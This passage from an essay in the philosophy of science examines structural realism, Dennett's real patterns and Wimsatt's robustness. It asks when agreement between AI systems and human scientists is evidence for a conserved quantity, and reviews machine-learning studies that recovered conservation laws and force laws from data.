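Dennett asks whether a pattern is in the data. Scientific realists usually make the stronger claim that successful theories describe what lies behind the data. They argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Their opponents point out that scientists later abandoned many successful theories, and they expect the same to happen to today's theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, John Worrall introduced structural realism into contemporary philosophy of science in 1989 because he took both arguments seriously. Structural realism is the view that science is right about the relations between things in the world even where it is wrong about what those things are.

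Worrall's main example is the theory of light. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. He thought light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all of space. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory made light a wave in the electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually gave up the ether but kept Fresnel's equations unchanged. For light that hits glass head-on, both theories give the reflected share as ((n − 1)/(n + 1))², where n measures how much the glass slows light. Ordinary glass has an n of about 1.5, so it reflects about (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04, or 4%, of the light.

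Fresnel and Maxwell thus reached the middle grade of agreement, since their equations convert into each other but their concepts of light differed. Ladyman goes further than Worrall and argues that structure is all there is. In a passage reproduced in Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002), Bas van Fraassen describes Ladyman as following Weyl in treating invariance as the clue to that structure.

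Structural realists have to say which relations they mean. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have any structure. The claim that the world has *some* relations with the form of Fresnel's equations is therefore almost trivially true. Structural realists usually respond by counting only relations that involve laws or causes, such as how the reflected light would change if the glass were denser. This makes their view less purely structural, but it also makes it a claim that could be false.

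Van Fraassen rejects both kinds of realism. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. A scientist can accept such a theory without believing what it implies about unobservable things. He thought the success of science was no miracle, because scientists discard the theories that fail. This explanation applies even more plainly to neural networks, since training consists of changing whatever predicts badly. An anti-realist can also use it to explain why Fresnel's equations survived. The equations fitted the measurements, so any acceptable successor had to reproduce them.

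### Two laws that scientists later restricted

Conservation of mass and mirror symmetry are good tests for these accounts, because scientists agreed on both for a long time and then found that neither holds in every case.

Antoine Lavoisier made the conservation of mass a principle of chemistry in the late eighteenth century. If you burn 2 grams of hydrogen in 16 grams of oxygen, you get 18 grams of water. The reaction also releases about 286,000 joules, however, and according to Einstein's E = mc² this energy has a mass. Dividing by the square of the speed of light gives 3.2 × 10⁻¹² kilograms, so the water is lighter than its ingredients by about three billionths of a gram. No ordinary laboratory balance could detect this. When two heavy forms of hydrogen fuse into helium, on the other hand, about 0.4% of the mass of the ingredients goes into energy. (A sealed box that let no heat or light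 escape would keep its weight in both cases, because the energy inside would still contribute to it.)

Mirror symmetry, which physicists call parity, is the claim that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. Weyl counted reflections among the physical symmetries. Kempe, in *Errata for WEYL’s Symmetry*, quotes him as saying that "nothing has shown up indicating an intrinsic difference of left and right", and notes that physicists found such a difference four years after Weyl's book came out.

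Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang noticed in 1956 that no experiment had tested mirror symmetry for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested it and published the result in 1957. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. When the nuclei spun anticlockwise as seen from above, more electrons came out downwards than upwards. In a mirror on the wall, the same nuclei would spin clockwise and the electrons would still come out mostly downwards. But when the experimenters reversed the field so that the real nuclei spun clockwise, the electrons came out mostly upwards, which showed that the process in the mirror does not occur in nature.

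| Standard | Conservation of mass | Mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Weyl: invariance under the true symmetries | False as a general law; the exact invariant is total energy | False as a general law; left and right differ objectively |
| Dennett: compression | Real pattern in chemical weighings | Real pattern in data on gravity, electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force |
| Ladyman and Ross: compression and prediction | Real for new chemical reactions, but does not extend to nuclear ones | Real for those three forces, but does not extend to the weak force |
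| Worrall: relations that survive | Survives as an approximation when little energy is released | The mirror-symmetric equations of electromagnetism survive unchanged |
| Van Fraassen: empirical adequacy | Adequate to chemists' observations, but not to all observations | Adequate to observations of those three forces, but not to all observations |

The two laws failed in different ways. When a reaction gives off energy, the products have slightly less mass than the ingredients, so the chemists' law is slightly wrong even in chemistry. Mirror symmetry appears to be exact for some forces and fails badly for another. Weyl's definition doesn't fit the first kind of failure well, because under it a change either leaves the laws as they were or doesn't. Dennett's definition fits it better, because it allows for patterns with some noise, and the error here is only about one part in six billion.

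Weyl's standard better explains what changed in 1957. If reflections were symmetries, left-handed and right-handed processes would differ only in their labels. Because they are not, a physicist could explain to someone on a distant planet which hand is the left one by describing Wu's experiment, as long as the planet is made of matter and not antimatter. Physicists now expect symmetry under a combination of reflecting a process, reversing the direction of time and replacing particles with antiparticles, as Kempe also mentions. Weyl's search for the true group therefore continued with a different candidate.

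In the parity case, any number of learners with data only on gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force could have found mirror symmetry independently. They would have been right about those forces, but their agreement would not have been evidence about whether the weak force has the same symmetry.

### Different laws at different scales

Some critics of the convergence hypotheses think such limits are normal in physics. They describe physics as a patchwork of theories, each accurate at certain scales, without smooth connections between them. If they are right, a learner that studied one scale would have no reason to arrive at concepts that suit another, and a learner that studied all of them might also end up with a patchwork.

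Much depends on whether the limit connecting two theories is regular or singular. In a regular limit, one theory turns gradually into the other. At 1% of the speed of light, for example, Newton's formula for the energy of motion differs from Einstein's by less than a hundredth of one per cent, and the gap shrinks steadily at lower speeds. In a singular limit, the behaviour close to the limit differs in kind from the behaviour at it. Light reflected inside a coffee cup, for example, forms a bright curve called a caustic, where many rays crowd together. The brightness at the curve is infinite if you treat light as rays, but finite, with fine fringes beside the curve, if you treat it as waves. Each halving of the wavelength makes the wave peak about a quarter brighter, without end, so the wave result never settles down to the ray result. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued from cases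 like this that physicists need concepts belonging to neither theory alone to describe what happens between them.

These cases are a good reason to doubt that all capable learners will end up with one unified picture of the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that the patterns at each scale are real. Dennett's favourite example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. The rule only switches cells on and off, yet certain patterns of five "on" cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen without calculating every cell, provided that no stray debris destroys the glider. Gliders exist even though the cells determine everything they do.

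By the same reasoning, light rays are real patterns away from caustics, and lens designers rely on them. Critics can correctly object that an observer chose the scale, as with temperature, but the grid still determines whether there are gliders at that scale.

Even the concept of energy applies only within limits. Scholz notes that in general relativity the quantities corresponding to energy and momentum exist mathematically, but usually lack a physical meaning independent of the observer and the coordinates. Energy is conserved as usual in special relativity, or where spacetime is regular enough. A machine that learned from an expanding universe might reasonably not treat energy as central to its physics.

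### Patterns that people don't use

If reality doesn't depend on people noticing it, machines should sometimes find real patterns that people have missed. Dennett expected the same of creatures with different senses or interests from ours.

In image recognition, researchers had found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network put it in the wrong category. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues disputed the common view that this was just a malfunction. They took photographs from ten categories, altered each one until a trained network misclassified it, and relabelled it with the wrong answer. A picture that looked to any person like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63%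 of them right, where guessing would have given 10%.

The fresh network must have learned cues for cats from pictures in which people see no cat. Ilyas and colleagues called such cues non-robust features, because they help predict the category but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. In a stricter version of the experiment, they always replaced a given category with the same wrong one, so everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to a wrong answer. The network still got about 44% right.

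These features pass Dennett's test because they make the labels more predictable, so the labels can be described more briefly. They also work on new photographs from the same collection. The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether they are suitable objects for science or artefacts of the way networks process images. The question is hard because artefacts can also be regular and predictive. A lens flare can help you predict where the sun was, but it comes from the camera, and a scientist who took it for an object in the sky would be mistaken.

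We can find out by testing the feature on data from a different source. If it still predicts cats in photographs from other photographers, cameras and file formats, it probably has to do with cats. Otherwise, the pattern was real but specific to the original collection of photographs. For an invariant, too, we have to establish both that the pattern is real and whether it belongs to the spring, the sensor that tracked it or the program that processed the readings.

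### What agreement could support

Agreement between AI systems and human scientists can't settle whether Worrall or van Fraassen is right. Both expect successful learners to reproduce the equations that fit the observations, and they disagree only about what else to believe. Agreement also can't establish that a symmetry is on Weyl's final list. Physicists generally accepted parity as a symmetry of nature until experiments showed that the weak interaction violates it.

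Agreement between two discoverers can support the more limited claim that an invariant is a real pattern in Ladyman and Ross's sense, within the range of conditions they examined. But one discoverer is enough to support this claim if its formula shortens the description of the data and predicts new cases. A second discoverer mainly helps guard against artefacts, because a pattern produced by one learner's instruments or processing should disappear when a different learner studies the same phenomenon. If both learners use the same instruments and process the data in the same way, the artefact will appear twice.

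## When is agreement between discoverers evidence that a finding is real?

The best-known case of agreement between different instruments comes from the early twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin convinced most of them by showing that very different experiments gave nearly the same value for a single number.

### Thirteen routes to one number

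Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen, and in the equivalent amount of any other substance. Chemists knew how heavy molecules were relative to each other, but not their weight in grams. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), Perrin explained that chemistry couldn't settle this because its laws would stay the same if every atom became a billion times smaller. Physicists had estimated the number from the viscosity of gases, but their results ranged from 40 to 120 × 10²² and relied on simplifying assumptions, such as that molecules are spheres. Perrin thought that only agreement between "entirely different paths" would be convincing.

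One of Perrin's own methods used grains suspended in water and just large enough to see under a microscope. Air thins out with height, and a gas with heavier molecules thins out faster. Perrin expected the grains to behave like very heavy molecules. In round numbers, the density of oxygen at 0°C halves every 5 kilometres. If the number of grains in equally cold water halves every hundredth of a millimetre, a distance 500 million times shorter, then each grain must weigh 500 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for buoyancy. If that weight is 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, a molecule weighs 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 60 × 10²² molecules.

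Avogadro's number can also be calculated from radioactivity. Radium gives off helium atoms, and Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger found a way to count them one at a time. A gram of radium emits about 34 billion per second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ per year, which make 39 cubic millimetres of gas. Avogadro's number of molecules fills about 22.4 million cubic millimetres, so the number is about 62 × 10²².

By 1913 Perrin had a list of thirteen values for Avogadro's number, from phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the light inside a hot furnace. They all lay between 60 and 75 × 10²². If thirteen values had fallen at random between 40 and 120 × 10²², the chance of their lying so close together would have been about one in fifty million.

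Perrin admitted that one could restate these results without mentioning molecules. Every equation on his list contained Avogadro's number, so eliminating that number would leave twelve equations about visible things. For example, the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace would predict how fast tiny spheres spread out in water. Someone who shares van Fraassen's view could believe all twelve equations and remain neutral about molecules. Perrin objected that nobody could have found the equations without the idea of molecules.

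### Why several methods are better than one

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. A robust result is therefore invariant under changes of method. Wimsatt adds that scientists should find out how far this invariance extends and explain where it fails.

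His argument for robustness is about how errors build up. If each step of an argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, a twenty-step argument will be free of error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But if three independent methods each have a 5% chance of misleading us, the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

Wimsatt thinks the same reasoning explains why Galileo, Descartes and Locke regarded shape as a property of objects themselves, and colour as partly a product of the observer. We can both see and feel a shape, but we can only see a colour.

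### When methods share a mistake

We can multiply the chances of error in this way only if the errors are independent, and Perrin's list doesn't fully meet this condition. Four of his thirteen values came from suspended grains, and each was between 8% and 15% higher than the modern value of 60.2 × 10²². An error in measuring the grains could have affected all four values.

Scientists can also bring results into agreement by checking outliers more carefully than the rest. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out a method for estimating Avogadro's number from sugar solutions. According to the Einstein Papers, its results at first differed from those of other methods. Einstein later corrected a mistake in his derivation and obtained 65.6 × 10²², which the Einstein Papers note was close to the values from gases and from the radiation of hot bodies. A similar mistake that happened to give the expected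 value might have escaped notice.

Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists named mesosomes. Any number of laboratories could have reproduced them by preparing their samples in the same way. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that biologists recognised mesosomes as artefacts when they found that the structures depended on how they had prepared the sample.

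Shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared techniques. Wimsatt's main example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a whole group, even if it harms the individuals that have it. By the 1970s, biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he went back to twelve of the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection on its own. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five.

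Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice against it doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames common habits of simplification, such as treating a group as just a collection of individuals. In machine learning terms, the modellers shared an inductive bias. The mesosomes, by contrast, came from how people prepared the data.

### A method counts when it rules out a rival

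Complete independence is rare, but Schupbach thinks it is a mistake to ask how much of it is enough. His example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown suspected that the motion was peculiar to this pollen, which was unusually large and cylindrical, so he tried pollen from other plants. He then tried powdered minerals to see whether the motion came from a vital force in living matter. Everything he tried moved. Later scientists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued.

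These experiments were far from independent, because most of the set-up stayed the same and a fault in one would probably have affected the others. Yet scientists were right to treat them as different in the way that mattered, so Schupbach uses them as counterexamples to three definitions of independence. The first requires that one result not make another more likely, the second that the methods fail independently, and the third that each result add the same support whether or not we know the others.

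On Schupbach's account, agreement from a new method adds evidence for a finding when the method can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results did not. The favoured hypothesis must predict that the new method will give the same result, and the rival must predict that it won't.

The gain depends on how plausible the rival was. Suppose that, after the experiments with pollen, we give a 40% probability to moving molecules, 40% to a vital force and 20% to everything else. We now test powdered rock. It is certain to move if molecules are responsible, certain not to if a vital force is, and has an even chance of moving otherwise. If the rock moves, the probability of molecules rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Testing another kind of pollen would have left the probability near 40%, because pollen should move under both main hypotheses.

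Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this account has limits when the methods are models, and models do seem to need more care than experiments. If two models of predators and prey differ in one assumption and give the same result, we learn that that assumption doesn't produce the result, but not that real animals behave this way. Similarly, an AI system that finds an invariant in a simulation has learned about the simulation, and someone still has to check the invariant against nature.

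### How much is an AI system's agreement worth?

A shared cause is something other than the truth of a finding that would lead two discoverers to the same finding. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much it matters. Suppose an invariant is as likely to be real as not, and each discoverer reports it with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't. A report is then eight times as likely if the invariant is real than if it isn't. After human scientists report it, the odds that it is real are 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889. If an AI system then reports it independently, the odds rise to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985.

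Now suppose that, with probability s, a shared cause forces the AI system to report the invariant whether or not it is real. Otherwise, the system behaves like an independent discoverer. Its report then multiplies the odds by

(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.1(1 − s)).

If s is 0.5, the factor is 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64, instead of 8. The table gives the factor for several values of s, along with the factor for ten AI systems that all report the invariant.

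| s | Factor from one AI report | Probability after the human report and one AI report | Factor from ten unanimous AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.985 | about 1 billion |
| 0.1 | 4.32 | 0.972 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.929 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.896 | 1.01 |

The last column assumes that a single shared cause either forces all ten systems to report the invariant or affects none of them. With s = 0.5, all ten report a real invariant with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or 0.554, and a spurious one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰, or just over 0.5. The ratio is 1.11, so ten unanimous systems provide weaker evidence than one. Ten independent systems would all find a real invariant only about 11% of the time, so unanimity points to the shared cause, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

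More capable systems would help only a little. If each one were certain to report a real invariant, the factor for ten agreeing systems would rise from 1.11 to 2. The factor can't exceed 1/s, however many systems agree.

In this example, some disagreement would be much better evidence than unanimity. If nine of the ten systems report the invariant, the shared cause can't have acted, and the odds rise by a factor of about 30 million. Even an even split raises them by a factor of about 18. These figures assume that the cause forces every system or none, whereas a real bias would probably push most systems in the same direction, with a few exceptions. Still, occasional disagreement is a sign that the systems were able to disagree.

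Agreement is also stronger evidence when the systems have different faults. If each of the ten had a separate cause of error, again with s = 0.5, their reports together would multiply the odds by 1.64¹⁰, or about 138.

### What would lower s?

Explaining the agreement between AI systems and human scientists by shared bias or human data amounts to claiming that s is high. The invariants could still be real under either explanation. Schupbach allows for such rivals, which are compatible with the favoured hypothesis but would stop the evidence from supporting it. Ruling out the rival restores that support. In the example, showing that s is 0 instead of 0.5 would raise the value of one AI report from 1.64 to 8.

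The most obvious step for human data is to train a system on measurements alone, or to withhold every text that mentions the invariant. A sharper test is to give the system measurements from altered physics. It will report the textbook law if it repeats the texts it was trained on, and the altered law if it follows the measurements. By this test, Huang and colleagues' results for the Beer–Lambert law suggest a high s.

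Even with the text removed, the data still reflect people's choices about what to measure. Agreement would be better evidence if the system had started from video or unsorted sensor readings, or had chosen its own experiments.

None of this would lower s if the shared cause is a bias in the learners rather than something in the data. To lower it, researchers need learners with different biases, or worlds in which the suspected bias leads to the wrong answer. For example, a spring with friction has no useful conserved quantities, so researchers could use it to test a system that is too ready to find them. Researchers could also estimate s by running a system in many simulated worlds that lack a given invariant. With the numbers above, the system should report the invariant in 10% of these worlds if there is no shared cause, and in 55% of them if s is 0.5.

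A shared bias can also weaken the evidence from agreement more than the formula suggests. If human scientists have reported an invariant that isn't real, a bias may well have misled them, and a system with the same bias would probably make the same mistake. The value of s would then be higher for false invariants than for real ones. If it is 0.9 for false ones and 0.5 for real ones, the system reports a false invariant with probability 0.91 and a real one with probability 0.90, so its agreement is no evidence that the invariant is real.

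### Successful theories that were false

Even independent discoverers might agree on something false because it works. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the history of science to argue against the realists' inference from a theory's success to its truth. He argued that a theory can succeed even though the things it describes don't exist, as theories about the ether and about phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, did for a time. He also argued that a theory can fail even though the things it describes exist. Atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists gave it up, and Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years.

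Another theory on his list, the caloric theory, included a false conservation law. It held that heat was a fluid, caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. If you mix a kilogram of water at 20°C with a kilogram at 60°C, the theory correctly predicts two kilograms at 40°C. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to explain why sound travels about 18% faster than Newton had calculated. But you can warm water by stirring it, for as long as you like, without taking heat from anything else. The conserved quantity is energy, and heat is only one form of it.

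In the Bayesian example, Laudan's objection affects the figure of 0.1. If discoverers often report false invariants because these fit the observations, the right figure might be 0.4. Each independent report would then only double the odds, and a human report and an AI report together would give a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.985. However, a list of failures doesn't show how often successful theories fail, because it leaves out the ones that have survived.

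Realists usually reply that scientists rarely abandon a successful theory completely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, much of the debate is about whether some parts of a theory are more likely to survive than others. In *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, Worrall responds to Laudan's challenge by trusting the equations, since physicists kept Fresnel's after they abandoned the ether. Other realists say that we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. For example, predicting the temperature of the mixed water requires assuming that the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, but not that heat is a fluid.

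Critics answer that these parts are easy to pick out in hindsight. Most nineteenth-century physicists thought that light waves needed an ether just as sound waves need air, and would have put the ether among the parts to keep.

I think Laudan's objection is stronger against claims about what heat or light is made of than against claims about invariants. Conserved heat is a real pattern in mixing experiments, and the prediction of 40°C is as accurate now as it was in Laplace's day. But as with mirror symmetry, independent learners that had studied only these experiments could not know where the pattern fails.

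## Have machines recovered conservation laws and force laws from measurements alone?

Machines have worked out the energy of a pendulum from motion-tracking data, counted the conserved quantities of a planet's orbit, and recovered Newton's law of gravity. In every case, people supplied something besides the data, such as the variables, a test of what makes a good law, or part of mechanics. The results are evidence about nature only to the extent that the data could have led to a different answer.

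### Energy from a moving pendulum

BACON and other early programs searched tables of numbers for laws. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) tracked the motion of real apparatus: a weight held between two springs on an air track, a pair of weights with three springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). They calculated velocities and accelerations from the recorded positions, then ran symbolic regression with arithmetic, sine and cosine as building blocks.

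A search for any formula that stays constant would mostly find trivial ones. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every x, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) hardly changes when x is small. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula on whether it predicted how one variable changes relative to another.

For example, when the frictionless spring is at (x, v) = (0.6, 0.8), its position is changing at the rate 0.8 and its velocity at the rate −0.6, so the measured ratio is 0.8/(−0.6), or −1.33. If x² + v² is constant, any small change in v has to be offset by a change in x, which requires a ratio of −v/x, also −1.33. If x + v were constant, the ratio would have to be −1, so that formula scores badly. 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) also fails, because it could stay constant only if x didn't change. sin²x + cos²x is constant whatever the ratio is, so the measured ratio can't test it.

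The program returned about ten formulas for each system, from short and rough to long and accurate, and the researchers chose one by hand. Accuracy usually jumped at a particular length and improved little after that. In all their experiments, the formula at that length was an exact textbook law. The simplest systems took minutes. The double pendulum took 30 to 40 hours, or 7 to 8 hours if the search started with terms from the laws of simpler systems.

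The kind of law the program found depended on which variables it was given. From positions alone, it found that the pendulum moves in a circle. When it was also given velocities, it found energy laws, and when it was given accelerations, it found equations of motion. When the researchers removed sine and cosine from the functions it could use, it returned a polynomial that closely approximates the pendulum's energy.

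The range of the data mattered as much. From data on only the double pendulum's fast, chaotic motion, the program produced conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly right at speeds where gravity makes little difference. From data on only slow swings, it produced approximations that hold for small angles. It found the exact energy law only after the researchers combined the two sets of data. Two such programs could easily have produced the same wrong law if both had used data on only fast motion.

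### Did the scoring rule contain the physics?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program had found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". The mathematician Christopher Hillar and the neuroscientist Friedrich Sommer disputed this. Science, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment, and they posted it online as *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012). Schmidt had already written a rebuttal to a 2009 version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*.

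Their simpler complaint is that the published score doesn't distinguish good formulas from bad ones. For systems with more than two variables, Schmidt and Lipson's supplement gives a more complicated rule that accounts for how changing one variable changes another. To do this, the rule puts the measured ratio into the formula's prediction, so the prediction always matches the measurement.

Applying this rule to x + v for the spring shows the problem. As v changes, x + v changes at a rate of 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, where the 1 comes from v itself and the −4/3 from the accompanying change in x. As x changes, x + v changes at a rate of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The predicted ratio is (−1/3)/(1/4) = −4/3, exactly the measured value, although the spring doesn't conserve x + v. Hillar and Sommer proved that the same cancellation happens for every formula, and found the score flat when they tried it on the original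 air-track data.

The program found the right laws, so it presumably used some other rule. Hillar and Sommer think it compared the plain ratios, as in the spring example above, with a choice of sign. With one sign, the rule selects the energy. With the other, it selects v² − x² for the spring, which is not conserved, since it is 0.28 at (0.6, 0.8) and −1 at (1, 0). This formula is twice the Lagrangian (the kinetic energy minus the potential energy), from which physicists derive equations of motion. According to the supplement, changing the sign can switch between the two kinds of formula.

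Hillar and Sommer argue that this rule already incorporates physical laws. With the first sign, it tests for a consequence of Hamilton's equations, the general equations of motion that physicists derive from a system's energy. With the second, it tests for Newton's second law, at least when the kinetic energy has its usual simple form. They conclude that the claim to have used no prior physics "appears to be false".

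This claim is too strong for a single spring or pendulum. In these systems, given that v is the rate of change of x, the rule with the first sign requires only that the formula's value stay constant as the system moves, which is the definition of a conserved quantity.

The objection is much stronger for systems with several parts. Suppose two weights are joined by a spring and touch nothing else. If the rule pairs each position with its own velocity, it requires the changes within each pair to balance separately. Energy passes this test because of Newton's second law. Total momentum fails because each weight's momentum keeps changing and only the sum stays constant. Such a rule would therefore favour energy and reject a valid conservation law.

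Even so, a rule that favours energy doesn't specify the energy of a given device. In a later experiment, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and lengths, fitted the program's formula to each, and searched for the pattern in the coefficients. The only number common to all of them was 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared, which the scoring rule couldn't have supplied.

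The designers' contribution is easier to see in other methods, such as *SINDy-PI*, which looks for a short combination of terms from a list that people compile in advance. Its developers say that compiling the list is the hardest part of finding a physical law, because a list long enough to contain the law also makes the method sensitive to noise. They gave only one example, a double pendulum with friction.

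### Counting invariants without writing them down

A program can avoid the choice of formulas if it only counts conserved quantities. Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, based such a method on geometry. The states of a spring form a plane, with position along one axis and velocity along the other. If nothing were conserved, the motion could wander over the whole plane. Because energy is conserved, it stays on a circle, which has one dimension instead of two. Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension in this way, so

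number of conserved quantities = dimensions of the state space − dimensions of the surface that the motion fills.

Four numbers describe the state of a planet orbiting a star in a plane, two for position and two for velocity. The planet repeats the same elliptical orbit, so its states form a closed, one-dimensional curve. There must therefore be 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities.

We can see what they are by placing the star at (0, 0) and choosing units in which the strength of its gravity is 1. The planet starts at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2). Half an orbit later, it reaches its farthest point from the star, (−2.571, 0), with velocity (0, −0.467).

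| Quantity | Nearest point | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, ½ speed² − 1/distance | 0.720 − 1 = −0.28 | 0.109 − 0.389 = −0.28 |
| Angular momentum, x × v_y − y × v_x | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | (−2.571) × (−0.467) = 1.2 |
| Direction from the star to the nearest point | Along the positive x-axis | Along the positive x-axis |

The ellipse's direction is the least familiar of the three conserved quantities, and it stays fixed only because gravity follows an inverse-square law. If gravity weakened slightly faster with distance, the ellipse would turn a little on every orbit. After many orbits, the motion would fill a two-dimensional surface, and the number of conserved quantities would drop to 4 − 2 = 2.

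The hard part is measuring the dimension of a surface from a finite set of points. Liu and Tegmark add small random errors to the points and train a neural network to undo them. On the spring's circle, for example, an error might move the state (1, 0) to (1.05, 0.08). The network can learn that the new point is too far out, but it can't determine how far the point has slid along the circle, because other states on the circle could have produced it too. Its best estimate is therefore close to (1.00, 0.08). After ten thousand repetitions, the returned points are spread out along the circle but hardly at all across it. Each direction with almost no spread counts as one conserved quantity.

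The count was right for all five systems they tried, including the planet and three bodies attracting each other. They then used symbolic regression to look for 13 formulas and found 10. For the planet, they found the energy and angular momentum but not the direction of the ellipse.

They also tried the planet with altered gravity, and the program found fewer conserved quantities, as expected. For example, if the force falls off with the distance to the power 2.01 instead of 2, the direction is approximately conserved for about a hundred orbits and then no longer counts as conserved. This matters for the question of shared bias because a program that was simply inclined to report the three textbook quantities would have kept reporting them.

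Liu and Tegmark say the method needs no knowledge of the subject, but someone must still decide which numbers make up the state. If we record the spring's acceleration a as well as its position and velocity, the state has three dimensions, the motion still traces a curve, and the count of conserved quantities rises from one to two. The extra "conserved quantity" is a + x, which is zero in every possible motion of the spring. Setting it to zero gives the spring's equation of motion, so the method has not found a second quantity like energy. Liu and Tegmark give the example of a video in which one pixel always stays black, so its colour counts as conserved.

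The method also assumes that a motion eventually visits every region its conserved quantities allow, which isn't always true. When Liu and Tegmark released the double pendulum with both arms at about 65 degrees, it repeated the same path, and the method counted three conserved quantities, even though a double pendulum generally conserves only its energy. None of the five test systems had friction, but a spring with friction should also give a wrong count. Its spiral is also a curve, so the subtraction gives 2 − 1 = 1, although the spring has no useful conserved quantity.

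The follow-up, *AI Poincaré 2.0*, takes differential equations as its input instead of recorded motion. Its users must already know the law of motion, so it can't show that a machine would find conservation laws from measurements.

### Comparing whole motions

*Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić, 2022) compares the shapes of many motions of the same system. It treats each motion as a cloud of points and ignores the order in which the points occurred. It defines the distance between two clouds as the least movement needed to bring the points of one onto the other.

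For the spring, the clouds are circles, and moving every point straight outwards or inwards turns one circle into another with the least movement. The distance between two circles is then the difference between their radii. Circles with radii of 1, 2 and 4 are at distances of 1 (first to second), 2 (second to third) and 3 (first to third). Since 1 + 2 = 3, the three motions lie along a line, and one number, which rises with the energy, is enough to locate each. If locating them had taken two numbers, there would have been two conserved quantities.

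This method finds invariants without a neural network, and its output is easy to compare with ours. For a pendulum, ranking 200 simulated motions by the program's number gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by energy, with a rank correlation of 0.9997 (where 1 means the same order). Rank correlation is the right test for agreement up to a change of variables because it ignores the units and the shape of the curve relating the two quantities. With heavy noise added to the data, the correlation was still 0.998. The program could even recover the spring's energy from positions alone.

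For the planet, the program found three quantities that differed slightly from the textbook's. It returned half the length of the ellipse, combined with the ellipse's direction, where the textbook uses the energy. The length and the energy are equivalent, since the energy is −1 divided by the full length. In the example above, the length is 1 + 2.571 = 3.571, so the energy is −1/3.571, or −0.28. The length is more natural for a learner that works with shapes, while physicists prefer the energy because they can also use it for springs and kettles.

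Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how they chose to measure the distance between two states. There is no standard way to compare a metre with a metre per second, so they rescaled most of the data to give each variable the same maximum. A different scale may make a conserved quantity easier to detect or hide it in the noise. They also report choosing a single cut-off for deciding which quantities were real, after trying a range of values.

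The designers' choices mattered most for the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water and has infinitely many conserved quantities. The program found exactly three, which was the right answer for the features it was given. The designers had effectively fixed that number in advance by supplying the height of the water and its change between neighbouring points, because only three of the conserved quantities can be written in those terms.

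### Gravity from thirty years of planetary motion

The last two studies used only simulated motions. A program that finds energy in a simulation of Newton's equations has found something the programmers put there. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) wanted to show that the approach also works on the real solar system.

The researchers used positions and velocities from HORIZONS, a NASA service, for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data covered 33 years at half-hour intervals. They trained their system on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

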